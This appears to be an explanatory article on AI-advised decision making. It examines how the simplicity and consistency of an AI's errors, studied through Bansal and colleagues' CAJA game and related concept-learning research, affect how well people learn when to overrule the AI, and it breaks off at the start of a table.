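# How the simplicity and consistency of an AI's errors affect the accuracy of human-AI teams

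## How people decide when to overrule an AI

In many workplaces, an AI now recommends an answer and a person decides whether to follow it. The accuracy of such a human-AI team depends on how often the AI is right and how well the person can tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. For example, when a patient is about to leave hospital, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) predicts whether the patient will return within 30 days and advises the doctor whether to enrol them in a follow-up programme. The programme makes a return less likely, but it is expensive, so the hospital wants to keep it for the patients who need it. The doctor knows that the classifier is sometimes wrong and has to decide whether to overrule its recommendation.

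In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) imagine a classifier that is right for 95% of patients and a doctor who has concluded, after a year of working with it, that she can trust it on the elderly. If she is correct, she can accept its advice on elderly patients quickly and spend more time on the others. If she is mistaken, some elderly patients will go home without support they needed, despite the classifier's high overall accuracy. Her belief can also become outdated if developers replace the classifier with one that errs on different patients.

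The 95% figure is made up for the example. *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure* (Bayati, Braverman and colleagues, 2014) describes a real classifier of this kind, built from 793 hospital visits and tested on 379 later ones. Its AUC, or area under the curve, was 0.66. This is the chance that the classifier gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who came back than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The task was still hard in 2026, when *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* (Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues) reported an AUC of at most 0.645 from six learning methods tried on the records of 881 patients, though for a longer window and a broader mix of illnesses. A doctor with advice of this quality has many more errors to catch than the doctor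 in the example.

### The decision cycle and its terms

The experiments at the centre of this subject come from Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*. They study AI-advised decision making, an arrangement in which the AI recommends and a person accepts or overrides the recommendation. It runs as a repeating cycle of four steps:

1. The environment supplies an input, *x*, such as a patient's record.
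2. The AI recommends an action, *h(x)*, such as enrolling the patient.
3. The person makes the decision, *u*.
4. The environment returns a reward, *r*, which depends on the decision, on the action that would have been best, and on other costs such as the person's time.

The team's score is the sum of its rewards over many cycles. The fourth step matters most for learning, because the person can learn when to trust the AI only from the outcomes. The scheme treats trust as all or nothing, so it does not cover a doctor who moves her opinion only part of the way toward the recommendation.

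The person needs to learn the AI's error boundary. Formally, this is a function that takes an input and the AI's output, and returns "true" if the output is the correct action and "false" otherwise. It is easy to confuse with the decision boundary, which separates inputs that get different answers from the AI. Suppose the classifier recommends the programme for two patients, only one of whom would have come back. Both patients are on the same side of the decision boundary because they got the same answer, but they are on opposite sides of the error boundary because that answer was correct for only one of them. The error region is the set of inputs on which the AI is wrong, or is much more likely to be wrong.

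In this literature, a mental model is a person's belief about which inputs the AI gets right and which it gets wrong. Bansal and colleagues write it as a function from *x′* to true or false, where *x′* contains only the features the person can see. These may differ from the features the AI uses. For example, a doctor may know that a patient does not take her tablets, which the electronic record omits, while the classifier may use recent test results that the doctor has not looked at. The doctor then has to describe the classifier's failures in terms that may not fit them exactly. A richer mental model could use probabilities instead of true or false, and could account for the AI's confidence.

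In *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making*, Bansal (2021) argues that a person's mental model of an AI becomes important when she can't easily verify its recommendations. If she can check them quickly and reliably, she can do that each time instead. Predicting readmission is a case where the mental model matters, because nobody can look up in advance whether a patient will return.

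When a person's mental model of the AI doesn't match its error boundary, they either take the AI's advice when it is wrong (a false accept) or reject it when it is right (a false override). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, call these mistakes over-reliance and under-reliance. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, call them detrimental adherence and detrimental overriding. They also name the two good outcomes, correct adherence and corrective overriding.

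Counting all four outcomes separately is useful because team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct, can rise even if people haven't learned where the AI's errors lie. Mishra and colleagues had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could see that the AI's reading of the photographs agreed with its reading of the specifications, which led them to follow its advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Following the advice more often can raise team accuracy simply because most of the advice is right.

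Bansal and colleagues proposed that three properties determine how hard the error boundary is to learn. Parsimony is how simply a person could describe the error region. For example, "small circles" takes two conditions, and "small circles or red squares" takes four. Stochasticity is how uncertain the errors remain once a person knows the features she can see. Task dimensionality is the number of features a person can see for each case. In their experiments, teams generally scored higher with simpler regions, more consistent errors and fewer features.

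### The CAJA game

Such experiments would be hard to run on working doctors. Researchers cannot set a hospital classifier's errors at will, and differences in the doctors' medical experience could easily hide any difference in how well they understood the AI. Bansal and colleagues therefore built CAJA, an open-source web game that requires no expertise in medicine or any other field.

The player works on an assembly line. Box-like objects arrive one at a time, and the player must decide whether each is defective. An AI called Marvin recommends an answer. The player either accepts it or presses a button marked "Compute", and the game reports the result and adjusts the score.

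The game assigns the correct labels at random, so a player who learns that one blue square was defective knows nothing more about the next one. No player can start out better at spotting defects or improve with practice. But the errors made by Marvin, the game's AI, follow a rule. In one version, Marvin is wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The only skill players can learn is to work out the rule and use it to decide when to overrule Marvin.

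Each object has features that the player can see, such as its shape, colour and size, and others that she cannot, such as its contents. Marvin has access to all of them, which gives the player a reason to think it has information she lacks. It also lets the researchers make Marvin right about one small circle and wrong about another that looks the same. They gave different workers different rules of the same form, in case some colours or shapes were more noticeable than others. One worker might face errors on red squares, for example, and another on blue circles.

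The Compute button stands in for the person doing the task herself, without the AI. It always gives the right answer. Its cost is the time and effort that she could have spent elsewhere, and the game represents this by paying nothing for it:

| Player's choice | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | gain 4 cents | lose 16 cents (false accept) |
| Compute | 0 (false override) | 0 |

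Suppose the player believes that Marvin is right about an object with probability *p*. Accepting then earns an average of 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents, while Compute always earns 0. The two are equal when *p* is 0.8, so to earn the most on average, she should accept only if she is more than 80% confident that Marvin is right.

That threshold equals Marvin's overall accuracy. In the companion paper, Bansal and colleagues set Marvin to be right 80% of the time and note that always accepting and always computing both have an expected value of zero. (*Beyond Accuracy* has the same payoffs but gives no accuracy figure.) A player who knows only Marvin's overall accuracy therefore has no reason to prefer either button, and she can earn money only by learning which cases Marvin gets wrong.

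A worked example shows how much that knowledge is worth. Take 100 rounds in which Marvin is right 80 times and wrong 20 times:

| How the player behaves | Final labels correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 80 | $0.00 |
| Always computes | 100 | $0.00 |
| Computes on all 20 errors and accepts the rest | 100 | $3.20 |
| Computes on 10 of the errors and accepts the rest | 90 | $1.60 |
| Computes on all 20 errors and on 20 sound recommendations | 100 | $2.40 |

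A player who knows the error region perfectly earns 80 times 4 cents, or $3.20. The maximum for the last 50 rounds, over which Bansal plots many of the scores, is $1.60. The lower rows show that a false accept leaves the player 16 cents worse off than the best choice would have, compared with 4 cents for a false override. When in doubt, she therefore loses less by suspecting Marvin too widely than too narrowly.

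The example also shows the difference between team accuracy and team score, which is the total payoff after subtracting the costs of mistakes and human effort. The player who always computes gets every label right but earns nothing, because she does all the work herself. Since Compute is always right, a false override in CAJA reduces the payoff without reducing accuracy. The published results are mostly scores, and a higher score in this game can come from fewer wrong labels, less wasted effort or both.

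Bayati and colleagues estimated the stakes for a hospital, putting the average cost of a readmission at $13,679. They considered a programme that costs $1,300 per patient and cuts the chance of readmission by 35%. It pays for itself when the patient's risk of readmission, multiplied by 0.35 and by $13,679, exceeds $1,300, which means a risk above about 27%. At that price, enrolling everyone would have added 3.2% to the hospital's readmission costs, while choosing patients by their predicted risk would have saved 3.8%.

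Again as a worked example, the same figures give the cost of each of the doctor's possible mistakes. Enrolling a patient who would have stayed well wastes $1,300. Leaving out a patient who would otherwise have come back forfeits an expected saving of about $3,500, net of the programme's cost. Her costs are lopsided, like the player's, at a little under three to one, but hers depend on which way the classifier is wrong. She should be at least 73% sure before she accepts "do not enrol", and only 27% sure before she accepts "enrol", whereas the player in CAJA needs the same 80% for either of Marvin's answers. The doctor also has no Compute button, so when she overrules the classifier she relies on her own judgement, which can also be wrong.

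### The players and the exclusions

Bansal and colleagues recruited their players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They hired 25 workers for each version of the game and paid them $20 an hour on average. They then excluded the bottom quarter of workers by performance "to remove spam". If they applied the cut within each version, about 19 workers remained in each.

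It is reasonable to exclude people who click at random to collect a fee, since their scores don't measure learning. But the researchers filtered on performance, which is what they set out to measure. A low score may come from a worker who was not trying, but it may equally come from one who tried throughout and never found the rule. The second worker's failure is evidence of how hard the rule was to find. A check unrelated to the score, such as a question about the instructions, would have separated the two better.

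Dropping the lowest scores raises the averages. If scores followed a bell curve, removing the bottom quarter would raise the mean by about 0.4 standard deviations and shrink the spread among the remaining players by about a quarter. The published averages describe only the top three quarters of players, so a designer should expect an ordinary user to score lower.

The effect of the exclusions on comparisons between conditions is harder to predict. The paper does not specify whether the researchers removed the bottom quarter of workers from each condition or from all conditions pooled together. If they removed it from each condition, and a difficult version of the game produced many players who never caught on, then the cut raised the average score more in the difficult version than in the easy one, and the true gap is wider than the published one. If they pooled the workers first, the difficult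 versions lost more people than the easy ones, which would also tend to hide their difficulty. Either way, the exclusions probably made the effects look smaller, but this is a guess about how the scores were distributed, and only the individual results could settle it.

Neither *Beyond Accuracy* nor the matching chapter of Bansal's thesis reports a significance test, which calculates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference as large as the one observed. With 19 workers in each of two conditions, the averages would have to differ by roughly two thirds of a standard deviation to be significant in a conventional test. A modest difference between two versions of the game is therefore weak evidence. The researchers ran many versions, with between two and seven visible features, and a difference in the same direction across most of them is stronger evidence than any single comparison.

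## How people learn where an AI fails

A new player of CAJA knows how often Marvin is right but not which objects it gets wrong. Many rules could describe Marvin's errors, and the player can use the result of each round to rule some out.

Suppose, for example, that each object she sees is small or large, red or blue, and a circle or a square. If she expects Marvin to fail on objects that meet one, two or three conditions, there are 26 possible rules. Marvin then gets a small red circle wrong, and only seven of the rules cover that object. If it next fails on a small blue circle, colour cannot be part of the rule, which leaves "small", "circle" and "small and circle". A right answer on a small square eliminates "small", and a right answer on a large circle eliminates "circle". A player who forgot nothing and drew every inference could therefore identify "small circles" from two errors and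 two right answers.

Real players need longer, partly because they don't know what form the rule takes. The three features make eight kinds of object, and Marvin could in principle fail on any combination of them, so there are 256 possible error regions. A player who considered all 256 possible would have to see every kind of object before she could be sure which region was right. If she guesses that the rule is short, she has fewer regions to consider, but she will sometimes settle on a short rule that is wrong.

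### From the first errors to a settled rule

Bansal and colleagues tracked players' learning by their regret, the gap between the reward a player earned in a round and the reward she would have earned if she had known Marvin's error boundary. Average regret fell over the rounds, and Bansal adds in the thesis that it converged to zero for most users. Early in the game, regret was highest in the rounds where Marvin was wrong, because players had not yet learned when to override it and accepting a wrong recommendation reduces the reward more than overriding a correct one.

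Those users do not include the bottom quarter, which would have contained most of the players who never found the rule. The average can also be misleading about how individuals learn. If each player finds the rule suddenly but at a different point in the game, average regret will still fall gradually.

One worker, whose log the researchers published, learned the error region in steps. She could see three features, and the error region was small circles. Early on, she accepted Marvin's wrong answer about a small red circle, and afterwards she began to override it on small red circles. She then lost money several times on small blue circles, which she hadn't expected Marvin to get wrong. According to a label on the log, she also overrode Marvin on red circles in general at one stage, apparently including a large one that it had right. She eventually learned to override it on small blue circles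 too, but then again accepted a wrong answer on a small red circle. After that, she treated all small circles alike. She made most of her wrong decisions before round 45 and few after it.

If Marvin was right 80% of the time in this version, it had made about nine errors by round 45, whereas the perfect reasoner in the worked example needed only two. But the researchers inferred the worker's beliefs from her clicks, and other interpretations are possible. For instance, she could have made her last mistake because of a memory lapse rather than a wrong rule. She is also a single case, which the researchers chose as an illustration.

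Bansal and colleagues use her log to distinguish two ways in which a mental model can be partly correct. An over-fitted mental model misses some of the cases in the error region, as hers did when she suspected only small red circles. An over-generalized mental model includes cases that don't belong there, such as all small objects. A belief can also have both faults, which the researchers say may happen when a person generalizes too early from the wrong feature. Her suspicion of red circles is an example. When the true error region is small circles, these beliefs lead to different mistakes:

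| The player thinks Marvin fails on | False accepts | False overrides | Mental model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small red circles | Small blue circles | None | Over-fitted |
| All small objects | None | Small squares | Over-generalized |
| Red circles | Small blue circles | Large red circles | Both |
| Small circles | None | None | Correct |

The researchers also asked workers to describe when they thought Marvin, the AI, was wrong, and compared these descriptions with the workers' scores. They labelled each description correct, partial, unsure or wrong without looking at the worker's score. Bansal reports that workers with correct descriptions scored highest, followed by those with partial ones. The unsure and wrong groups scored lowest.

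This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign beliefs to workers. An attentive worker may be better both at stating the rule and at remembering to apply it. If the comparison pooled several versions of the game, workers with an easy rule would also have been more likely both to describe it correctly and to score well. Knowing the rule very likely still raised scores, since CAJA offers players no other way to do consistently better than zero, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. The researchers could have measured this by telling a random half of the players the rule and comparing their scores with the rest.

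### What people find out after overriding

A player with an over-fitted mental model loses money whenever she meets a case that the model misses, so she is likely to discover her mistake. An over-generalized model can last much longer. If a player overrides Marvin on every small object, she never accepts its advice about small squares and may never find out that the advice was good. This is the problem of selective feedback, in which what a player learns depends on what she chose to do.

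This problem affected CAJA less if players saw the correct answer after pressing Compute, because they could then compare it with Marvin's recommendation. They could learn nothing about Marvin from the payment, which was always zero. Bansal and colleagues write that players received feedback and a reward based on their final decision, but they do not state whether the feedback included the correct answer.

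If a player found out whether the AI, Marvin, was right only when she accepted its advice, she could correct an over-generalized model of its errors only by accepting advice she distrusted. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that Marvin is right about small squares. Accepting its advice once costs her 6 cents on average. If it turns out to be right, she can accept its advice on every later small square and earn 4 cents each time. Given the even chance, the test pays for itself if she expects to see more than three more small squares. If she puts the chance at only one in ten, the test costs 14 cents on average and she would need to see more than 35. When a quarter of the objects are small squares, she will see only about 25 in 100 rounds. Given what she believes, it would then be sensible never to check, even if Marvin is in fact always right about small squares.

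People do get stuck in this way. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief that persists despite extensive experience a "learning trap". Their participants saw cartoon bees and decided whether to approach each one. A combination of two features marked the dangerous bees, much as "small" and "circle" together mark Marvin's errors. When participants learned the outcome only for bees they approached, fewer than a quarter found the two-feature rule. Most relied on a single feature and so avoided many harmless bees. When participants learned the outcome for every bee, most found the full rule.

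Selective attention can make such a trap harder to escape. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) calls one form of it the attentional learning trap. Someone who decides that colour marks the dangerous bees may stop noticing their other features. She also avoids every bee of the colour she thinks is dangerous, so she never sees the evidence that would change her mind.

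The zero payment for Compute is ambiguous as well as uninformative. Moustafa, Sheynin and Myers (2015), in *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior*, studied a classification task in which some choices led to a reward, some to a punishment and some to no feedback. A participant who got no feedback might have avoided a punishment or missed a reward. Similarly, a CAJA player who presses Compute may have avoided a loss or passed up a gain.

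If regret did converge to zero for most CAJA players, they escaped the trap that most participants in the bee experiment fell into. This is most likely because the CAJA players could see the correct answer after pressing Compute, though they may also have tested Marvin occasionally. The exclusions probably contributed too.

In the hospital example, the doctor gets clear feedback about the classifier only from patients she doesn't enrol in the programme. If she enrols a patient who then stays well, she can't tell whether the programme prevented a return or the patient would have stayed well anyway, so she can't tell whether the classifier was right. This happens both when she overrules a recommendation of "do not enrol" and when she accepts a recommendation of "enrol".

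### Learning the failures of trained models

Marvin's errors in CAJA followed a rule that the researchers had written. Two years earlier, *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) had tested whether people could learn the errors of a real machine-learning model, where nobody had chosen the pattern. The model, called Vicki, answered questions about photographs and got about 62% right on a standard test. Some of its habits were easy to notice. It often answered "2" to "how many" questions, and when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole picture.

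People overestimated Vicki at first. The researchers showed 88 people with no experience of Vicki a series of photographs with questions, and asked them to predict whether it would answer each one correctly. They predicted success about 75% of the time, but Vicki succeeded about 62% of the time.

In the main experiment, each participant saw a single question, such as "What time is it?", paired with 100 photographs. The first 50 were for training and the last 50 were a test. After each training photograph, some participants found out whether Vicki had been right. The others got no feedback, and nobody got feedback during the test. The researchers hid Vicki's answers throughout, because participants could have checked them against the photographs.

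Participants who got no feedback during training correctly predicted whether Vicki, the AI, would succeed or fail in 62.7% of test cases, a little better than the 58.3% they would have scored by always predicting success. Those who got feedback were right about 76% of the time. Each condition had only two people for each of seven questions. The participants who got feedback also had an easier job than someone working with an AI, because they got it on every training case and had no advice to accept or override.

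Each participant saw only one question, so some of the gain may have come from learning how often Vicki answered that question correctly, rather than which photographs Vicki got wrong. A second task, in which participants guessed Vicki's exact answer, gives better evidence that they learned more than how often it was right. Always giving Vicki's most common answer to the question would have been right 31% of the time. Participants who had received feedback were right 51% of the time, compared with 21% for those who had not.

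Chandrasekaran and colleagues also tried giving people more information. They showed some participants Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, and others which parts of the photograph or question had most influenced it. Neither produced a significant improvement over feedback alone. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see false patterns in this extra information.

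Some participants trained on groups of photographs for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed that answer correctly 69% of the time during training, compared with 49% for people who trained on single photographs. But when everyone was tested on single photographs, those who had trained on groups scored 42% and the others 51%. Grouping the photographs made Vicki's habits easier to spot but did not seem to help people recognise them in single photographs.

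Feedback also matters with today's language models. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with an AI adviser. The researchers varied how often the adviser was right, but not which kinds of question it got wrong, so the study tests only part of what a CAJA player has to learn. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the adviser 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without that feedback, they followed it 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

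Outside an experiment, people often don't get such feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people tend to ask language models about things they don't already know, which makes errors hard to notice. The results of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear, and they depend on much more than the advice.

Even with prompt feedback, people did not always act on what they had learned. In the first of the four experiments, 123 students had four conversations that established the adviser's record, and then a fifth in which it argued against their original answer. Students whose adviser had been wrong all four times rated it as frequently incorrect (5.6 on a seven-point scale). Each question had only two possible answers, so students who expected the adviser to be wrong again could have kept their original answer. Yet 61% of these students adopted the adviser's answer. The researchers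 had chosen a fifth question that the student was unsure about, and across the experiment students were easier to persuade when they were initially less confident.

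## Simple and complex error regions

After seeing a few errors, a player of CAJA can work out that Marvin, the game's AI, fails on small circles. If Marvin fails on both small circles and red squares, the pattern is harder to find, because a player who sees errors of one kind learns nothing about the other. To study how much such differences matter, Bansal and colleagues needed a way to measure how simple an error region is.

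### Counting conjunctions and literals

They write an error region as a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough for the AI to fail. Each alternative is a conjunction, meaning a set of conditions that must hold together. Each condition, or literal, pairs a feature with a value, such as "size = small". Logicians call this layout disjunctive normal form. For example, suppose that a readmission classifier gives bad advice about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", its error region is:

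(age = old ∧ blood pressure = high) ∨ (age = young ∧ blood pressure = low)

This region has two conjunctions with two literals each. If the classifier failed only on older patients with high blood pressure, its error region would have one conjunction and would be more parsimonious.

The same region can have several descriptions. "Small red objects or small blue objects" has two conjunctions, but if red and blue are the only colours, it describes the same region as "small objects". The number of conjunctions is therefore only meaningful for the shortest description.

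A real classifier's error region may not fit such a short formula. It might depend on a weighted sum of twenty measurements, for instance. Bansal and colleagues chose this type of formula because it let them vary the region's complexity in a controlled way. They argue that any other choice would have made comparisons harder and required more assumptions about how people mentally represent the region.

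How easily workers find a rule depends on which features it uses as well as its length, since they may notice colour before size. Giving workers different rules of the same form evens this out when there are many workers. But only about 19 were left in each version, so some versions may have had more of the noticeable features by chance.

### Scores for different rules

Bansal and colleagues first compared rules with one conjunction and rules with two, keeping two literals in each conjunction. Players scored higher with one conjunction. The researchers concluded that developers should look for models whose error regions need few conjunctions.

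They also varied the number of features that players could see. Scores generally fell as players saw more features, even though the rule stayed the same length. The rule "small circles" has two literals whether a player sees three features or six, but with six she has more possible rules to consider.

If each feature has two values, a player who sees three features can choose a pair of them in three ways, and each pair has four combinations of values, which makes 12 possible two-literal conjunctions. With six features, there are 15 pairs and 60 conjunctions. If the rule could have any number of literals, there would be 26 possible conjunctions with three features and 728 with six.

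For a perfect reasoner, however, having six features to consider instead of three would make little difference. Suppose she knows that the rule has two literals, and every kind of object in the error region is equally likely to appear. The first error leaves three possible rules if she sees three features and 15 if she sees six. An average of 1.5 rules remain after three errors with three features, or after five errors with six. If Marvin is right 80% of the time, it makes about ten errors in the first 50 rounds, so she would almost certainly know the rule by then in either case.

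The plots in Bansal's thesis show scores for only the last 50 rounds. In those rounds, seeing more features lowered the real players' scores, though it would hardly have affected a perfect reasoner's. The players had seen enough evidence but probably had trouble remembering and comparing it, so a written record might help. Bansal and colleagues suggest a scratchpad that summarises the AI's observed errors, and they expect it would help people cope with a slightly more complex error region.

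More surprisingly, players scored higher with more literals when the rule had a single conjunction and the number of visible features stayed the same. By the formal measure, "small red circles" is less parsimonious than "small circles", so it should have been harder to learn. The researchers suggest that extra literals make the errors more specific. Whether this explanation is right depends on how the game produced the errors.

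### Whether the AI's accuracy stayed the same

Adding a conjunction to a rule usually enlarges the error region, and adding a literal to a conjunction shrinks it. If the game had shown every kind of object equally often, a longer conjunction would have made Marvin more accurate, and scores would have risen even if players had learned nothing.

The table below is a worked example that uses the game's payoffs to check this over 50 rounds. It assumes that each feature has two values, all combinations of features are equally common, and Marvin is wrong about every object that fits the rule.

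| Literals in the rule | Marvin's accuracy | Score for always accepting | Score for knowing the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | −$0.50 | $1.50 |
| 3 | 87.5% | $0.75 | $1.75 |
| 4 | 93.8% | $1.38 | $1.88 |
| 5 | 96.9% | $1.69 | $1.94 |
| 6 | 98.4% | $1.84 | $1.97 |

Bansal's plot covers rules with two to six literals, on a scale from $0.50 to $1.50. If accuracy had varied as in the table, players with five or six literals could have scored more than $1.50 by accepting everything. They are unlikely to have averaged less than that, especially after the researchers removed the weakest quarter.

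The researchers therefore probably held Marvin's accuracy fixed. They had set it at 80% in the companion paper, and their conclusion in *Beyond Accuracy* refers to systems with "exactly the same accuracy". At 80%, a player who knew the rule would earn $1.60 in the last 50 rounds and one who always accepted would earn nothing, which fits the scale of the plot. If so, players with a single-conjunction rule had learned a good deal about it on average, even in the hardest versions.

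### How many kinds of object the AI gets wrong

*Beyond Accuracy* does not explain how the game kept accuracy constant. The simplest way would have been to draw an object from the error region in 20 rounds out of 100, however small the region. That method would have made some rules much easier to learn than others.

Suppose again that players see six two-valued features, which gives 64 kinds of object. A rule with two literals covers 16 kinds. Marvin makes 20 errors in 100 rounds, so each of these kinds appears only once or twice, and the player has to notice what all 16 have in common. A rule with six literals covers a single kind. The player then sees the same object 20 times, and Marvin is wrong about it every time, while each other kind appears about once. She can remember the object that keeps costing her money without working out a rule.

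This would explain why a longer description can be easier to learn, but the advantage depends on the failing cases coming up often. In a hospital, few patients would meet six particular conditions at once. A classifier that failed only on those patients would rarely be wrong, so the doctor might never see enough errors to recognise a pattern. The team could still do very well, but mainly because the classifier was accurate.

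The number of kinds of object may also explain why scores were lower when players saw more features. "Small circles" covers two kinds if the player sees three features and 16 if she sees six. A player who learns by remembering individual objects can remember two kinds but not 16.

It also makes the result for conjunctions harder to interpret. With three features, "small circles" covers two kinds of object, while "red squares or small circles" covers four. Adding the second conjunction made the rule longer and doubled the number of kinds that Marvin got wrong, and either change could have lowered the scores. A cleaner test would compare "red squares or small circles" with "small objects", which also covers four kinds. Few researchers have run such comparisons with an AI adviser, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a conference paper, describes research comparing patterns of AI error as scarce.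 But psychologists had compared categories of equal size long before the game existed.

### What research on concept learning predicts

In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins studied how people learn to sort eight objects into two categories of four. The objects differed in three two-valued features. There are 70 ways to choose four objects from eight, but many differ only in which feature has which role. For example, "all the small objects" and "all the red objects" have the same form. Removing such duplicates leaves six forms.

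Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that the difficulty of a category depends on the length of the shortest formula that describes it, counted in literals. The table translates the six forms into the objects of CAJA, and gives Feldman's lengths beside the order of difficulty from the 1961 study:

| Form | Objects in the category | Feldman's length | Difficulty in 1961 |
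|---|---|---|---|
| I | Small objects | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Red squares and blue circles | 4 | Second |
| III | Red squares and small circles | 6 | Joint third |
| IV | Objects with at least two of: small, red, square | 6 | Joint third |
| V | Small objects except small blue circles, plus large blue circles | 6 | Joint third |
| VI | Objects with exactly one or all three of: small, red, square | 10 | Hardest |

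Two of the lengths are too high, so the match is less exact than it looks. Feldman used approximate methods because finding the shortest formula is, in general, computationally very hard. Form III needs only the four literals "red", "square", "small" and "circle". Form IV needs five, because it can be written as "small and either red or square, or else red and square". With these corrections, forms II and III are equally long, yet people found III harder, probably because they could ignore size when learning form II but had to track all three features for form III.

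The measure used for CAJA has the same weakness. It gives forms II and III the same complexity, two conjunctions with two literals each. The researchers' example of a two-conjunction rule, "red and square or small and circle", is form III. Their blood-pressure example is form II if the doctor sees three features, because only age and blood pressure matter. If people learn error regions as they learned these categories, the doctor's rule would be easier to learn than the one about shapes. A developer comparing two models should therefore also count the different features a person would have to watch.

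Feldman tested the idea on 41 types of category, each defined on three or four features. Participants studied a screen of drawings that showed every member and non-member of an imaginary species of amoeba, and then classified each amoeba from memory. The amoebas' nuclei differed in shape, size, shading and number. Participants made more mistakes when the shortest formula for the species was longer, and fewer when the smaller of the two groups was labelled as the species. Together, these factors explained about half of the variation in performance.

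Feldman's participants saw all the examples at once, whereas CAJA players saw one object at a time and lost money while they learned. Feldman's experiment also used only categories that follow strict logical rules, which *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) called a "restricted domain". CAJA's rules belong to that domain, though, so the research should still be somewhat relevant to the game.

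The 1961 study supports the result for conjunctions. All six of its forms cover four objects, so size cannot explain why "small objects" was the easiest to learn and form VI the hardest. A second conjunction therefore probably makes an error region harder to learn even when the number of failing objects stays the same. We can't tell from the game's scores how much of their fall came from the longer rule.

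The result for literals doesn't contradict Feldman, who mainly compared categories with the same number of features and the same number of members. With six two-valued features, a conjunction of two literals always covers 16 kinds of object and a conjunction of three always covers eight. Because their sizes differ, the two conjunctions never belong to the same comparison, so Feldman's finding doesn't imply that the longer one must be harder.

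Formula length does not predict the effect of adding features. The shortest formula for "small circles" stays the same when players can also see colour, weight or texture, but scores in the game fell when features were added. Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether extra features make categories harder to learn, make them easier to learn or have no effect.

Vong, Hendrickson and colleagues (2019), in *Do additional features help or hurt category learning?*, found that the effect of extra features on learning depends on whether they are informative. They asked 886 people on Mechanical Turk to sort amoebas with 4, 10 or 16 features into two species, and told them the right answer after each of 100 attempts. In one condition, a single feature predicted the species 90% of the time and the others were useless. People who saw 16 features were about 15 percentage points less accurate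 than people who saw four. When every feature was 90% reliable, the number of features made no clear difference.

Vong and colleagues argue that people can learn from only a few features at a time. If all the features are informative, any few are enough, but if only one is, people have to find it among the rest. A CAJA player with a two-literal rule is closer to the second situation, because only two features matter. Players' scores may therefore not fall in the same way with an AI whose errors have many overlapping signs. For example, if a model misread photographs that were dark, blurred and crowded, a person who noticed any of these signs would have some warning.

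Bansal and colleagues recommend removing features that neither the AI nor the person needs. For other features, they advise developers to weigh the gain in the AI's accuracy against the harm to people's understanding of its errors. Experiments by Vong and colleagues suggest that this harm is greatest for features that carry no information about where the AI fails. Hiding a feature that does can make the errors harder to predict, because errors that follow a perfectly regular rule will seem partly random to a person who can see only part of the rule.

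## Consistent and random errors

A CAJA player who knows that Marvin, the game's AI, tends to fail on small circles may still lose money, because Marvin may get some small circles right and some other objects wrong. Bansal and colleagues call this inconsistency stochasticity and describe it with the probability that the AI is wrong about a case inside the region where it tends to fail and the probability that it is wrong about a case outside that region.

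When errors are completely consistent, the AI is always wrong inside the region and never outside it, so the pair is 1/0. The researchers' example is a readmission classifier that always gives bad advice about young patients with low blood pressure and good advice about everyone else. If its advice were good for 10% of those patients, the pair would be 0.9/0. Errors are one-sided when the second probability is zero and two-sided when the AI also fails outside the region. If the two probabilities are equal, the description is useless, because the AI is just as likely to be wrong outside the region as inside it.

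A description of an AI's errors can also be accurate without affecting what a person should do. In CAJA, a player gains on average from accepting Marvin's advice only when its chance of being wrong is below 20%. If Marvin were wrong 15% of the time inside the region and 5% of the time outside it, it would be three times as likely to fail inside, but a player should still accept its advice everywhere.

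### Where random errors come from

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why an AI's errors may not follow a clean rule. One is that developers often want a model that ignores exceptions, because a model that fits every oddity in its training data tends to do badly on new cases. They may therefore choose a simpler model that gets some unusual cases near its decision boundary wrong. For example, a classifier might recommend the follow-up programme for everyone over 75. Patients of 74 and 76 are much alike, so it will be right about some of them and wrong about others. A simpler model's error region may therefore be easier to describe, but its errors may be less consistent.

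Errors can also seem random because the person and the AI see different features. Suppose a classifier fails on every young patient with low blood pressure and a high result on a certain blood test. If the doctor can't see the test result, and 70% of young patients with low blood pressure have a high one, the classifier will seem to her to fail on 70% of young patients with low blood pressure and on no other patients (0.7/0). Showing her the result would make the errors look consistent again, but also give her another feature to watch.

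The third reason is that the outcome may be uncertain. Two patients with identical records can go home on the same day, and one may come back after a fall. Suppose 30% of the patients in one group return and 5% of those in another. A classifier that must output "will return" or "will not return" is most accurate if it predicts that nobody in either group will return. It is then wrong about 30% of the first group and 5% of the second. The doctor can learn which group is riskier, but neither she nor the classifier can tell which patients will return.

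Two-sided errors are therefore likely to be common in practice. The heart-failure classifier that Bayati and colleagues tested had an AUC of only 0.66, so it probably made errors on many kinds of patient, even if it made more on some kinds than others.

### When a complicated rule looks random

Errors that follow an exact rule can look random to someone who has the wrong rule in mind. Suppose that Marvin always fails on small circles and never on anything else, and that every combination of size, colour and shape is equally common. As a worked example, the table gives the error rates that players with different beliefs would observe:

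| The player thinks Marvin fails on | Error rate inside that region | Error rate outside it |
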